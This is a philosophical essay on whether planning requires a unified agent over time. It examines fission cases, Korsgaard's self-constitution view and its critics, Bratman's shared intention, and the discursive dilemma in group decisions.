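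Madden objects that this would not work as directly as Parfit supposes. Call the two people Lefty and Righty, and suppose the original person wanted Righty to travel. Both wake up with both quasi-intentions, so neither can act until he has worked out which of them he is. Someone who intends to phone at three has to notice when it is three, but she doesn't have to find out whether she is the person who is supposed to phone. Madden concludes that only first-personal intentions lead to action in the direct way neo-Lockeans need.

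Parfit had seen part of this problem in 1971. In a footnote, he says that the original person could give the two people different tasks only if he could tell them apart in advance, for example as the left-hander and the right-hander. He also notes that someone torn between duty and desire could not escape the dilemma by assigning duty to one of them and desire to the other, because the one assigned the duty would wake up just as torn.

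Madden is right that quasi-intentions of this kind involve an extra step. But the step is needed because the original person gave the two people different tasks, not because neither of them is the original. If he had intended only to write a paper, both would wake up intending to write one, and neither would need to know which side of the operating theatre he had come from. Madden himself finds it plausible, in discussing the argument from persistence, that both would inherit such an intention. So at least some intentions can lead directly to action by someone other than the person who formed them.

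### Is the agent part of what she intends?

This result gives a reason to doubt the first premise of the argument from content. If the original intended that he, the original, write a paper, neither Lefty nor Righty can do exactly what he intended. They must instead inherit something that each can apply to himself.

On one view, what a person intends is an action, such as writing a paper, with no subject included. Similarly, a recipe lists steps such as beating the eggs without specifying who should beat them, and whoever follows it takes the steps herself. When the researcher intends to submit an application, she doesn't need to include herself in what she intends, because the intention is hers and she is the one it moves to act. This would also explain why Lefty and Righty can work on their papers without first establishing who they are.

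The wording of an intention doesn't settle whether it assumes that the same person will carry it out, and linguists often suppose that phrases such as "to submit" have an unspoken subject. Wiggins discusses a similar question about memory, using the example of a paratrooper who forgets that he is to jump first and never notices that he did. Afterwards he remembers jumping, but he does not remember the first parachutist's jumping, even though he was the first parachutist. The example leaves open whether he remembers the jump as his own, and Wiggins concedes that it needs support from other examples. But he asks why it would matter if we could always rewrite "he remembers jumping" as "he remembers his own jumping". If the mere possibility of rewriting a sentence showed what it really meant, every philosophical analysis would be either wrong or circular.

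Ferrero (2013), in *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?*, rejects the first premise in a different way. He thinks people can intend that something be the case as well as intend to do something, and their own actions need not be part of what they intend. For example, the researcher can intend that the budget be correct by Friday, whoever ends up correcting it. Ferrero identifies what someone intends with the goal that distinguishes this intention from her others. That goal may be only remotely connected to what she does herself and may depend on other people's actions. In the limiting case, she achieves it just by watching things go well while ready to step in. Her pursuit of the goal must start with the exercise of her own powers, but in Ferrero's view this does not restrict what the goal can be.

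Madden could give up the first premise and still make his point about belief. Some philosophers hold that no one can intend to do something without believing that she will do it, and the belief "I will submit on Friday" has a subject. The researcher would then be part of what she must believe in order to have the intention, even if she isn't part of what she intends. Appealing to quasi-memory doesn't help, because on this view she can't set the belief aside and keep the intention. A neo-Lockean has to say that a less personal belief would be enough, such as the belief that whoever inherits the intention will act on it. People who expected to divide might manage with beliefs of that kind, but this has never been tested.

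An account may be able to mention representations of identity without being circular. Parfit grants in *Reasons and Persons* that we have to mention a person to describe what many of her intentions are about, but he denies that this commits us to saying that the intentions are hers, or even that she exists. Madden is also unsure whether this sort of circularity is vicious, and gives the example of explaining what it is to be funny by what people generally judge to be funny. That explanation is open to dispute, but it is surely more informative than saying that a joke is funny because it is funny. So the argument from content shows at most that people who plan think of themselves as persisting.

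### Does persistence help to cause the action?

The argument from persistence doesn't depend on what people think about themselves. If the researcher dies on Wednesday, she will not submit anything on Friday, whatever her intention represented.

Neo-Lockeans answer this argument with fission too. Suppose Righty writes the paper that the original person intended to write. The intention seems to have led to the writing through the same brain processes that would have operated if the original person had survived. Since Righty is not the original person, identity cannot have been one of the causes.

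In Madden's view, this answer wrongly assumes that only what happens inside the brain matters. Carrying out an intention usually takes time, and other things can interfere meanwhile. Suppose the original intended to publish the paper in a particular journal. Righty may succeed, but Lefty has the same paper and may have submitted it first, and the journal is unlikely to accept both. Either one is therefore less likely to carry out the intention than the original would have been after surviving in the ordinary way. Madden infers that personal identity makes people more likely to do what they intend, and is therefore a cause.

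He adds that the case is typical. If the original meant to find his wallet, Lefty and Righty will each tend to find it before the other does. The effect grows when intentions form part of a plan. Suppose that the original needed both his wallet and his keys to go shopping, and had a 90 per cent chance of finding each. If those chances were independent, he would have had an 81 per cent chance of getting to the shops. If fission halves each chance, Righty's chance of getting there falls to about 20 per cent.

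But Righty's problem is that he has a rival. A stranger who had independently written the same paper would threaten his chances in the same way. A neo-Lockean can state the condition that there be no rival successor without mentioning identity, and Parfit's criterion already includes it, since it requires that continuity not branch. On this theory, then, identity consists partly in the absence of branching and partly in the link between intention and action, and the first helps to cause the second. This need not be circular, just as friendship may consist partly in trust and partly in confiding in each other, even though friends confide in each other because of their trust.

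The harm the rival does also depends on what the original intended. Dividing would hurt his chances if he intended to find the wallet himself, but if he intended only that someone find it, as Ferrero's view permits, two people searching would do better than one.

Madden mentions that neo-Lockeans could also restrict their theory to intentions for the very near future, to simple bodily movements, or to the link between intending and trying. There would then be little time for a rival to interfere. He does not assess these proposals. They might protect a theory of personal identity but would be of little use to Bratman. A theory that covered the researcher's intention to press a key, but not the five days of work that made pressing it worthwhile, would omit most of what planning contributes.

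On the neo-Lockean theory, the plan of the researcher who dies on Wednesday fails because her death leaves no one with the intention to submit. The plan could have succeeded without her if someone had inherited that intention, as Lefty and Righty inherited theirs. But something still has to carry the intention from Monday to Friday, and in every actual case it is a living human body.

### Persistence without unity over time

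Parfit (1982) agrees about the body's role, saying that the continuities of memory, character and intention "in turn rest upon bodily continuity". Animalists, who hold that a person is a living animal, give the body a larger role. Madden's *Personal Identity and the Self* (2024) treats their view as a central position in the current debate. If animalists are right, the researcher may persist from Monday to Friday whether or not she plans anything, and her submission on Friday need not help to make her the same being who decided on Monday.

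Her unity over time could still come from planning. This claim is weaker than the neo-Lockean theory because it assumes that she persists and credits her plans only with integrating what she does at different times. The argument from content is compatible with it. When she intends to submit on Friday, she may well think of herself as someone who will exist then, but her plan does not have to make that true. The argument from persistence supports the assumption that she persists, since a plan cannot integrate her week unless something lasts through it. But persisting is not enough for this kind of unity, since Ferrero's pigeon persisted through its ten minutes of pecking without it.

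Someone might instead adapt Madden's arguments to challenge the weaker claim by replacing persistence with unity over time. Suppose the theatre-goer faces no execution but is certain that by tomorrow evening he will have lost interest and will stay at home. If intending to go requires believing that he will go, he can't intend to go. Forming an intention would then require confidence that one will stick to it, which looks like confidence in one's own unity over time.

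However, he does not need this confidence before he decides. On Monday morning the researcher may have had no idea whether she would submit an application on Friday. She came to believe she would when she decided to do it. The condemned man can't become confident that he will be alive tomorrow evening by deciding to see a play, because his decision does nothing to stop the execution. So people may have to rely on their persistence when they plan, but their decisions can give them reason to expect that they will later act as they intend.

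Her decision can give her this reason only if her decisions tend to last. If every intention she formed vanished overnight, she could not infer from Monday's decision what she would do on Friday. So she must tend to keep her intentions and act on them before a plan can integrate her week. This tendency is more than persistence, since someone in a permanent coma persists without it. But it is much less than a practical standpoint, and the researcher could have had it at sixteen, before she had made up her mind about revenge.

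## Does acting at all require being one agent?

At sixteen, the researcher followed her father's rule about slights or her teacher's, whichever came to mind first. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher at Harvard, thinks that to choose between such rules, a person needs a way of choosing that she regards as her own. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts has to regard herself as one agent, both at any given moment and over time. Replying to Parfit, she grants for the sake of argument that there is no deep fact about personal identity, but she thinks people still have practical reasons to regard themselves as unified.

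### One body, many motives

Korsgaard first asks what makes someone one person at a single moment. Someone reading an article may also be tapping her foot and feeling thirsty, and she has ambitions and plans that she isn't thinking about. Korsgaard explains what unites all of this with a thought borrowed from Aristotle, rather than with a soul or an inner subject. On this view, whatever sets a person in motion must in some sense be one thing, because however many things she wants to do, she ends up doing one of them.

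Korsgaard's main example comes from people with split brains. When surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the nerves that connect the two hemispheres, each hemisphere can work separately, and in some experiments neither seems aware of what the other is doing. She compares the hemispheres to a married couple, who share a home and, ideally, communicate. If the hemispheres disagree about what to do and each sends its own signals to the limbs, the two sides of the body will try to do different things. Something like this happened to a man with a split brain, who shoved at his wife with one hand and tried to hug her with the other. Unless the hemispheres agree, neither can get anything done. Korsgaard concludes that a person is unified at any given time because they must act and have only one body to act with.

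The rest of the argument concerns what it is like to make a decision. The researcher, with her draft open in one window and the train times in another, could not decide by waiting to see which desire won, even if the stronger one was bound to win. She had to look for a reason to favour one of them. She might have counted the strength of a desire as a reason, but that is different from letting it win. Korsgaard infers that anyone who deliberates must have some principle, or way of choosing, that she regards as expressing herself. It seems to her as if something besides her desires were choosing among them. Korsgaard denies that any such thing must exist, so she does not need the little person in the head whom Bratman was trying to avoid.

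### Choosing things that take time

Korsgaard doesn't think that having the same body for decades is enough for unity over time, because that body could house a series of agents, each unified only for a moment. She appeals instead to the things people choose, such as careers, friendships and family life, which take years. Even daily exercise makes little sense for someone who doesn't expect to be there for the benefits. She concludes that "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the usual view that people lead one life because they are one person.

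Korsgaard considers describing the pursuit of a plan over time as cooperation between successive occupants of a body. Monday's researcher needs Friday's to submit the application, and Friday's needs Monday's to have started writing it. But Korsgaard finds this misleading because it assumes that Monday's occupant already has reasons that concern only Monday. An agent gets her reasons from whatever she identifies with, and if the researcher identifies with being a scientist, that identity already extends into the future. Even a trivial action also takes time. Korsgaard therefore finds no clear content in the idea of an agent who exists only in the present.

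In choosing a career or pursuing a friendship, she writes, "we both presuppose and construct a continuity of identity and of agency". We can do both because people can presuppose something that doesn't exist yet. The claim would be inconsistent if the continuity had to exist before anyone could choose a career, since choosing one would then come too late to construct it. A novelist who ends her first chapter with an unexplained death assumes that she will explain it in a later chapter, and this assumption guides her writing until she has written that chapter. Similarly, when the researcher took up science, she assumed that she would continue with it, so she learned statistics, which made it easier to continue.

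This explanation works for unity over time but not for persistence, since the novelist, like the condemned theatre-goer, can't keep herself alive by making plans. Green (1999) argues similarly in the course notes *Korsgaard's Kantian view of personal identity* that the theatre-goer can't be the same agent in three months if he will have no perspective on the world by then, and that whether he will have one doesn't depend on his point of view as someone deciding what to do. Korsgaard can accept this, because she says that people's shared embodiment, together with their desire for long-term plans, forces unity on their lives. The body can then provide the persistence that long-term choices presuppose, while the choices construct the unity. But then it is too strong to say that someone is one continuing person *because* she has one life to lead.

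### Nations, states and replaceable bodies

Parfit could say that Korsgaard has conceded his point. If unity is only a means of coordinating action, it need not belong to individual human beings, since people could always act in groups. Korsgaard answers that they often do, and that there are agents of different sizes. Parfit had compared a person to a nation, which consists only in its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. She thinks a state is a better comparison. In her terms, a shared history and shared traditions make people a nation, but they become a state only by adopting a constitution, which gives them a way to resolve conflicts, make decisions and plan for the future. This requires only that the citizens treat certain people's decisions as authoritative, not that any further entity exist. People who live on one territory badly need such an arrangement, and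 Korsgaard thinks the psychological functions in one human body need it even more.

Korsgaard therefore treats the human body as the basic unit of agency, but only as long as technology stays roughly as it is. Thomas Nagel imagined a society in which everyone over thirty is replaced once a year by a replica made of new matter, which prevents ageing. He called each sequence of replicas a series-person. Korsgaard counts a series-person as one person, because it could carry out unified plans and keep up relationships with others. An animalist would presumably disagree, since no single animal survives the replacements. In a note, Korsgaard says that several copies existing at once would not be one person, because they would not necessarily lead a common life. By this test, Lefty and Righty, the two people produced by fission, are different agents even though they woke up with the same plans.

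Korsgaard's emphasis on agency also affects which changes she thinks a person can survive. Parfit counts the continuation of a belief or desire among the connections that unite a person over time. Korsgaard gives more weight to beliefs and desires that the person has arrived at or endorsed herself. She thinks people can survive even drastic changes if they bring them about themselves. A coward who chooses surgery to become braver may preserve her identity, though the same operation would threaten it if a mad surgeon forced it on her. Korsgaard leaves open what to say about people changed by a tragedy.

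Bratman gave special weight to plans and policies because they organise a life, but for Korsgaard it matters who made the change. This seems to require that someone already exists to make it, which becomes a more serious problem in her later work.

### Would tossing a coin be enough?

The hemispheres have to stop sending contrary orders, but they might manage this without a unified will. If the stronger signal always blocked the weaker one, the body would do one thing at a time, much as Ferrero's pigeon pecks at one seed and leaves the next. Korsgaard herself describes a case in which the hemispheres need very little to coordinate. People with split brains behave normally in everyday life partly because, when the left hemisphere turns the neck to look at something, the right hemisphere feels the tug and looks too. A tug on the neck is not much like a principle of choice, yet she says that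 such coordination requires unity of agency as well as communication, though not a common subject of experience.

Korsgaard could reply by distinguishing between blocking a signal and settling a disagreement. Suppose one hemisphere favours writing and the other favours a walk, and they agree to toss a coin. If both accept the result and help carry it out, they have adopted a way of making decisions, a simple constitution like the one citizens adopt when they form a state. But when one signal merely blocks another, the body moves without anybody having decided anything. This is a good reply to the suggestion that breaking ties could replace unity, at least for creatures that deliberate.

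But it also shows how little unity her argument requires. If the hemispheres toss the coin every morning, the body will write on some days and walk on others, and the application may never be ready. They need a more lasting arrangement only if they want something that takes longer than a day. Nearly everyone does, so Korsgaard's argument gives nearly everyone a reason to seek unity over time, but that reason comes from their long-term aims and not from the need to act at all. Her point that every action takes some time doesn't change this, because crossing a road takes only a few seconds.

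### Does regarding oneself as one make one so?

A prisoner digging a tunnel may have to regard himself as likely to escape, or he would give up, but needing to believe this doesn't make it true. Similarly, people may have to regard themselves as unified in order to act, whether or not they are. The dispute was well under way by 1997, when Simon Blackburn published "Has Kant Refuted Parfit?" Anomaly's *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* (2008) criticises several replies of Korsgaard's type, which hold that even if Parfit's metaphysics is correct, people have good practical grounds for rejecting it when they decide what to do. *Practical Identity and Practical Principles* (2019) objects on Kant's behalf that Korsgaard stresses the practical reasons for believing in a self and ignores whether the self actually exists.

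Korsgaard replies that people who call this unity an illusion assume that the theoretical point of view takes priority, which she disputes. Following Kant, she thinks people can view their actions in two ways. They can try to explain and predict them, as they would any other event, or they can ask which action to choose and what would justify it. The researcher can't decide whether to apply for the grant by predicting whether she will. While she is deciding, she has to regard herself as the one who will bring the action about, whatever the metaphysical facts are.

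Green asks why this should give the deliberative point of view priority, since explaining and predicting are as unavoidable as acting. He also doubts that the deliberative point of view helps with questions about identity that aren't about what to do. In a thought experiment by Bernard Williams, a man who expects to be tortured after someone alters his memories and character wants to know whether he will feel the pain. In a note on such cases, Korsgaard says that physical pain has less to do with which person someone is than almost any other psychological event. She thinks these cases show how strongly people identify with the animals they also are. That may explain the man's fear, but it doesn't settle whether he will feel the pain.

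Her argument is stronger for the unity involved in planning, because regarding oneself as unified can help to make it true. Citizens form a state partly by treating some decisions as authoritative in practice. If they called themselves a state but ignored every law and ruling, they would not have formed one. Likewise, if the researcher thought of herself as someone who never works on Sundays but worked every Sunday, her policy would not integrate her conduct. So regarding herself as one agent can help to unify her, but only if it affects what she does, and other people can observe whether it does. The theoretical point of view is therefore relevant to whether she has succeeded, even if it can't settle what she should choose.

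### Acting as self-constitution

In her earlier paper, Korsgaard argued that people have to regard themselves as one agent in order to act. In her book *Self-Constitution* (2009), she defends the stronger thesis that they make themselves one agent by acting. When someone chooses an action, she constitutes herself as its author.

Korsgaard thinks people have to unify themselves because they are self-conscious. On her account, instinct nearly always settles what other animals will do, as Chappell (2010) explains in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*. But a person who feels an impulse to run can notice it and ask whether she should. This divides her into the part that wants to run and the part that has to decide, and she must "pull herself together" by making a choice, which requires a principle of her own.

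Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, contrasts two models of how reason and passion are related. On the Combat Model, which she attributes to Hume, they are rival forces that struggle for control. On the Constitutional Model, which she finds in Plato and Kant, they have different jobs, with inclination proposing an action and reason deciding whether to take it. Korsgaard says that on this second model a person identifies with her whole constitution, which gives reason the job of ruling for the good of the whole, and not with her reason alone, as if her appetites were foreign to her.

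Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, uses Canada to illustrate how a constitution can let one part speak for the whole. If a Canadian political pundit demands that Iran stop developing its nuclear technology, he speaks only for himself. If the foreign minister makes the demand, Canada makes it, because Canada's constitution gives the minister that role. Millgram objected to Bratman that nobody inside a person can appoint one of her attitudes to speak for her. Korsgaard can answer that the person's constitution assigns the role, but Korsgaard then has to explain where that constitution comes from.

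Korsgaard also argues that the principle must be universal. She calls this the argument against particularistic willing, where willing particularistically means choosing an act for this occasion only, with no implications for any other. We can set it out as follows:

1. Someone who chooses between conflicting desires regards the choice as her own and does not merely watch to see which desire wins.
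2. She can regard it as her own only if she identifies with the principle on which she makes it.
3. Someone who willed particularistically would have no principle that extended beyond the present occasion, so she could identify only with the impulse she was acting on.
4. Nothing would then distinguish her from her impulses, and she would be a "mere heap" of them instead of an agent.
5. So anyone who acts must act on a principle that she would apply to all relevantly similar cases.

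Korsgaard identifies this requirement with Kant's categorical imperative. She allows that such principles are provisional, because nobody can think of every exception in advance. She also distinguishes the requirement from the moral law, for which she needs further arguments. A selfish principle can also apply to all similar cases. Garnett illustrates this with Korsgaard's example of two people who want the same object, where each accepts that the other has as good a reason to shoot him as he has to shoot the other.

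### Who does the constituting?

Korsgaard recognizes that her view invites a question, quoted in Berdini's doctoral thesis on agency: "How can you constitute yourself, create yourself, unless you are already there?" She answers that being a person consists in continually making oneself into one, so self-constitution is not a state that someone reaches first and then acts from. Chappell explains that this means maintaining oneself as much as creating oneself. Korsgaard's model is Aristotle's account of living things, on which a giraffe's activity is to go on being a giraffe. It keeps itself alive by eating and digesting, and it doesn't have to be complete in some further sense before it can start.

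A giraffe gets its start from its mother, but it is less clear how an agent gets hers. Chappell considers the worry that there must be a first occasion on which someone acts on principle. But many abilities develop gradually. If a child can't read on the first of June but can on the first of July, there may still be no exact moment when she became able to. The ability to act on principle could develop in the same way.

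Korsgaard's discussion of Kant's political philosophy suggests a further answer. She imagines a hundred people who want to form a state. Ninety-eight want to decide things by majority vote, and two want a man called Solomon to rule. The ninety-eight can't legitimately prevail just because they are the majority, since the dispute is about whether the majority should rule. On her reading, Kant solves this by supposing that somebody has come to power, perhaps illegitimately, and then sets up a republican constitution. From then on, the people rule themselves through the constitution, and its irregular origin no longer matters. Korsgaard uses this to explain why a person identifies with a constitution instead of with one ruling part, but it would also help with the puzzle. The researcher did not choose to be raised on her father's rule or to meet her teacher. If she now governs herself by principles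 that she can examine and revise, she may not need to have been a unified agent when she acquired them.

Schlosser, in *Review of Self-Constitution*, raises a problem for this answer. Korsgaard takes people to be truly responsible only if they create themselves, but if a choice brings the self into being, it is hard to see how that self can be responsible for the choice. Schlosser calls this the real paradox of self-constitution and finds no answer to it in the book. Korsgaard might reply that today's choice comes from someone whom many earlier choices have already shaped. When the researcher scores Martin's application, she has been practising fairness for ten years. But the further back we go in her life, the less of a self there is to hold responsible. That fits the way people treat children, but it means that her responsibility now depends partly on choices for which she was hardly responsible.

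Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, raises a related dilemma about acquiring new values. If someone's new value follows from the values she already has, she is only working out the implications of who she already was. If it doesn't, she does not bring the change about. Callard argues that endorsement, which Korsgaard emphasises, can't solve this, because people can endorse only what they already value. She thinks that plans to cultivate oneself, including the higher-order policies Bratman describes, face the same dilemma. She proposes that a person can be guided by a self she is trying to become and does not yet fully understand. The researcher at sixteen might have admired how her teacher treated people and tried to do likewise, long before she could have explained what was good about it.

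In each of these answers, something exists before the unified agent. Garnett uses the term "proto-agent" for what self-constitution has to unify. A proto-agent already has desires, and on Korsgaard's account it must also be able to notice them and choose among them. Her thesis is therefore compatible with the view that a system can begin to act and plan before it is unified. If her thesis is correct, acting and becoming unified go together, but it doesn't follow that unity comes first.

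### How much unity does an action need?

Garnett doubts that an agent has to identify with a principle. A desire about which desires to act on can also feel like an expression of oneself. Korsgaard might object that anyone who reflected further would see it as just another force within her. But someone can also step back from a principle and ask whether to go on following it. In practice, people stop reflecting when they have to act. According to Garnett, Korsgaard replies to this regress that nobody needs a further reason to follow principles that are part of what acting is. He objects that she can't use this reply here, because the argument against particularistic willing is supposed to show that there are such principles.

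Garnett also describes an apparent counterexample from Frankfurt. A mother concludes that the reasons favour giving up her child for adoption, but she can't bring herself to sign the papers. She still thinks the reasons favour adoption, but she sides with her desire to keep this child. Garnett observes that she need not want other mothers to act as she did, or want to do the same herself with a future child. Korsgaard could insist that the mother must be acting on some principle, such as not abandoning someone she loves. But the only reason to attribute that principle to her is that Korsgaard's theory requires it, and keeping the child seems to express who she is more fully than signing would have.

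Schlosser thinks the argument begs the question from its first step. Korsgaard (2014), in *The Normative Constitution of Agency*, describes a rival, naturalistic conception on which someone is an agent when certain of her mental states cause her movements. Its defenders can agree that she is more than a heap of desires, because her mental states may form an organised system. They deny that she must be a passive spectator whenever her desires settle what she does, because in their view being moved by a well-organised system of one's desires and beliefs is acting.

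Korsgaard recognises that if every action requires some unity, she has to explain how bad actions are possible. Her solution is that unity comes in degrees. A house with a leaking roof is a defective house, and only a complete ruin stops being a house. In the same way, an irrational action unifies the agent badly but is still an action. Garnett replies that this relies on two meanings of "unity". In a thin sense, an agent is unified if she has any constitution, meaning any principle that settles which of her desires she acts on. In a more substantive sense, she is unified only if her constitution is good. The argument against particularistic willing shows at most that agents need thin unity. Substantive unity might be like cleverness or agility, which are good for an agent to have but not necessary for being one.

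Korsgaard's character Jeremy shows the difference. He sits down to study for an exam but feels restless and goes for a walk. On the way, he sees an interesting book in a shop window, and as he goes in to look at it he meets his friend Neil, who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without drinking the beer, in too much pain to study. Korsgaard says each of his impulses leads to an action that undercuts the one before. But Garnett points out that Jeremy has followed one principle all evening, which is to act on his strongest desire. He also thinks a much better organised person could have the same evening. Suppose Jeremy had long been looking for that book as a present for his father, and was in love with Neil. He might then have had a good reason for each change of plan and still achieved nothing.

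Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, finds a similar gap in Korsgaard's two principles. One requires agents to take the means to their ends, and the other rules out ends and actions that they could not will universally. Neither determines how someone with several permissible ends should combine them into a coherent life. Jeremy could satisfy both and still not know whether to spend his evenings on exams, his father or Neil. Bratman's policies are meant to help with this, since a person can adopt one even when her values leave several options open.

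The gap also affects Korsgaard's account of unity over time. She discusses Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist who expects to inherit land and plans to give it to the peasants. He fears he will be more conservative by then, so he signs a contract giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. Korsgaard thinks he is at war with himself because he treats his future reasons as obstacles rather than as reasons. As Chappell reports, she also asks why he can't hold himself to the plan if his wife can hold him to it. He ought to consider whether his future attitudes will be justified and decide now which of the two views is right.

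Garnett answers that even a supremely virtuous person might have good evidence that she will decline morally, and might then have a duty to limit the damage in advance. She would be plotting against her future self just as the nobleman does. Korsgaard could say that the virtuous person expects to become irrational, whereas the nobleman only expects to have different values. But Garnett thinks this distinction doesn't support Korsgaard's conclusion. The nobleman could believe that every nobleman has reason to give his land to his own serfs, without accepting the public, shareable reasons that Korsgaard thinks unity over time requires. He too would then expect his older self to be irrational.

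A rational person also may not always have to resolve her conflicts. Chappell cites Martha Nussbaum and Bernard Williams for the view that being conflicted is sometimes the rational response to a situation. Korsgaard might reply that there are no values in the world to conflict, so conflict can only be a failure to unify oneself. Chappell compares this view with that of Blackburn, who also rejects realism about value and links rationality with unifying oneself. But Korsgaard and Blackburn both accept that valuing *feels* like responding to something in the world, and it often feels like responding to several things that can't be reconciled. Sartre's young man can decide to stay with his mother, on a principle he accepts as his own, and still think he is failing the Free French. Settling what to do gives him all the unity at a time that he needs to act.

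## Can several agents carry out a plan without becoming one agent?

Korsgaard's argument for unity starts from the fact that a person has only one body to act with. Two people have two bodies, so either can act while the other does nothing. Groups are a good test of whether a plan needs a unified agent because their members are clearly distinct. If two people can carry out a plan together and still be two agents, a plan can succeed without belonging to any one agent.

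Suppose the researcher and her brother decide to paint their father's house. They will need several Saturdays, and they disagree about the colour. Strangers on a crowded pavement also adjust to each other to avoid colliding, but they aren't walking together. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman explains the difference by saying that the painters have a shared intention, which he builds out of each painter's ordinary intentions.

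### What sharing an intention takes

First, each person intends that the two of them paint the house. This is more than intending to paint half of it while expecting the other to paint the rest. Bratman uses "paint the house together" in a thin sense that would also cover two people who merely happened to be painting the same house, because otherwise his explanation of acting together would be circular.

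Their intentions must also interlock, meaning that each intends that they paint the house partly because the other intends it too. Bratman (2014) contrasts this with what he calls the mafia sense of "We're going to San Francisco together", in which one man plans to throw the other into the boot of his car. The brother would come close to the mafia case if he planned to trick his sister into coming to the house and then lock the gate behind her.

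Each must also intend that they respond to each other as they work and that their more detailed plans fit together, or mesh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the example of two people who both want to paint a house, but one wants it all green and the other all purple. They can share an intention before they agree on a colour, but each must intend that they end up with plans they can both carry out, so they have to bargain. The researcher and her brother would also have to bargain over Sundays, if he wanted to work on them and she counted painting as work.

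Bratman adds that their intentions depend on each other. Other things equal, each will keep intending that they paint the house only if the other keeps intending it too. This may be because painting alone would be miserable, because one person can't move the long ladder, or because they have promised.

They must also expect to succeed. Ludwig (2015), in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, sets out this condition from Bratman's book *Shared Agency*. Each believes that if both intentions last, those intentions will lead them to paint the house, and that the two intentions depend on each other. Finally, all of this is common knowledge between them, so they can reason together about what to do next.

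Once these conditions hold, the plan norms that each sibling already follows as an individual largely explain how they coordinate, so Bratman doesn't need separate norms for the pair. The researcher's intention covers her brother's part as well as her own. If he can't paint the gable unless someone holds the ladder, means-end coherence puts pressure on her to hold it, and consistency rules out lending the ladder to a neighbour that Saturday.

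David Velleman raised a difficulty about the first condition. To intend something is to settle it, but whether they paint the house is partly up to her brother. If she can settle it, the activity doesn't seem to be shared, and if she can't, she doesn't seem able to intend it. Velleman proposes that each of them settles the matter on condition that the other does likewise, but critics worry that two people with such intentions could each keep waiting for the other. Bratman relies instead on the dependence between their intentions. She can be confident that her brother will keep his intention if she keeps hers, and that the two intentions together will get the house painted. He still controls his own decision even though she can predict it.

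In Bratman's example, two people paint a house together for different reasons. One can't stand the colour, and the other wants to get rid of the mildew. So they can carry out a plan together without sharing a practical standpoint.

Ludwig thinks people can act together with even less. Saboteurs may agree not to contact one another during a mission, so none can respond to what the others do. When the stakes are high, people may try something together with little confidence that it will work or that the others will stick to it, and if they succeed, they have still done it together intentionally. In another of his examples, Sue and Jake agree to paint half a house each, working clockwise from opposite sides. Through a misunderstanding, Jake starts further round than Sue expects. Their plans don't quite mesh, but each stops on reaching the other's starting point, and the house gets painted.

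Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient, so none of this refutes him. Ludwig objects that some of the conditions do not help make an intention shared, and that adding them is a little like requiring everyone to wear an orange hat. He concedes that, unlike the hats, they help keep the intentions stable. His cases matter to the question of unity because the people in them carry out their plans despite being even less integrated than Bratman's painters.

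### Have the painters become one agent?

Bratman denies that acting together generally creates a group subject, though he allows that it might in special cases. In *Three strategies for shared intention*, Butterfill (2025) describes any group agents in Bratman's theory of small-scale action as mere by-products of the individual intentions. Sebo reads the theory differently in *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, where he says that people who build a house because each intends that they build it are a collective agent, at least with respect to that activity. He goes on to model one person's stages on the members of a group.

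The disagreement is partly about what "agent" means. Sebo wants something that can bear responsibility for painting the house, and a pair of people may be enough for that. But if an agent is something with beliefs and aims of its own, the painting gives us no reason to believe in a third agent, because we can explain it by what the researcher and her brother each believe and intend.

Margaret Gilbert thinks this leaves something out. If Jack and Sue are walking together and he strides ahead, she is entitled to rebuke him, which suggests to Gilbert that he owes it to her to keep pace. As Bratman (2008) reports her view, people who act together have a "joint commitment" that makes them a "plural subject". This commitment can't be broken down into individual commitments, and no one can cancel it alone. The researcher can release herself from her own plan to apply for a grant, but on Gilbert's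 view she would need her brother's agreement to get out of painting the house.

Bratman accepts that people who act together usually have obligations to each other, often because they have made promises or encouraged each other's reliance, but he denies that acting together consists in having such obligations. Admirers of Ayn Rand could play in a string quartet while insisting that they owe one another nothing, and their intentions and skill would still explain how well they kept time. Even a plural subject need not be an additional agent. Butterfill suggests that twins running a three-legged race might share one intention to win, in the way that siblings share a parent, and the subject of that intention would just be the twins.

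A person can also belong to a group agent, if there are any, without sharing its intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a graduate student whose work on rockets is funded because the United States wants to win the space race. The student cares about a career, a family and the mortgage, but not at all about beating the Soviet Union. If states are agents, as Korsgaard thinks, the student helps carry out a state's plan without sharing its intention. So showing that the painters are still two agents doesn't settle what happens in groups that decide by a procedure.

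### How coherent members can make an incoherent group

Suppose three people, A, B and C, own a house together and decide by majority vote. They vote on whether to adopt the goal of repainting it this summer (G), whether hiring scaffolding (M) is necessary for that, and whether to intend to hire scaffolding.

| | Adopt G? | Is M necessary for G? | Intend M? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
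| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A wants the house painted, thinks this takes scaffolding, and votes to hire it. B wants the house painted but thinks ladders will do, so votes against hiring scaffolding. C agrees with A that the job takes scaffolding but doesn't want the house painted, so also votes against. None of them has made a mistake, yet the group has adopted an end, judged a means necessary and rejected that means, each by two votes to one. A person who did this would violate means-end coherence.

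If B is right about the ladders, the house may still get painted. But if A and C are right, the plan will fail even though no member is individually inconsistent.

The case applies the discursive dilemma, as Christian List and Philip Pettit call it, to plans. The dilemma first came up in work on courts with several judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version in which three colleagues arriving in Chicago will take the train only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. Each thinks the train fails one test, and each picks a different one. The train therefore passes every test by two votes to one, although all three colleagues oppose taking it. List also proved that the problem affects various ways of combining individual judgements besides majority voting.

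The researcher and her brother would avoid the owners' difficulty because both intend that they paint the house, whereas C does not intend that the three owners repaint. If C accepted the result of the first vote and came to intend this, C's own means-end coherence would create pressure to support hiring the scaffolding, and the motion would pass.

But cases of this kind can still arise when a group shares an intention. Suppose all three intend to repaint, and agree that they need scaffolding if and only if the gable needs paint and the ladder is too short to reach it. A believes that both conditions hold, B that only the first does, and C that only the second does. A majority then accepts each condition, but B and C, who are also a majority, deny that the group needs scaffolding.

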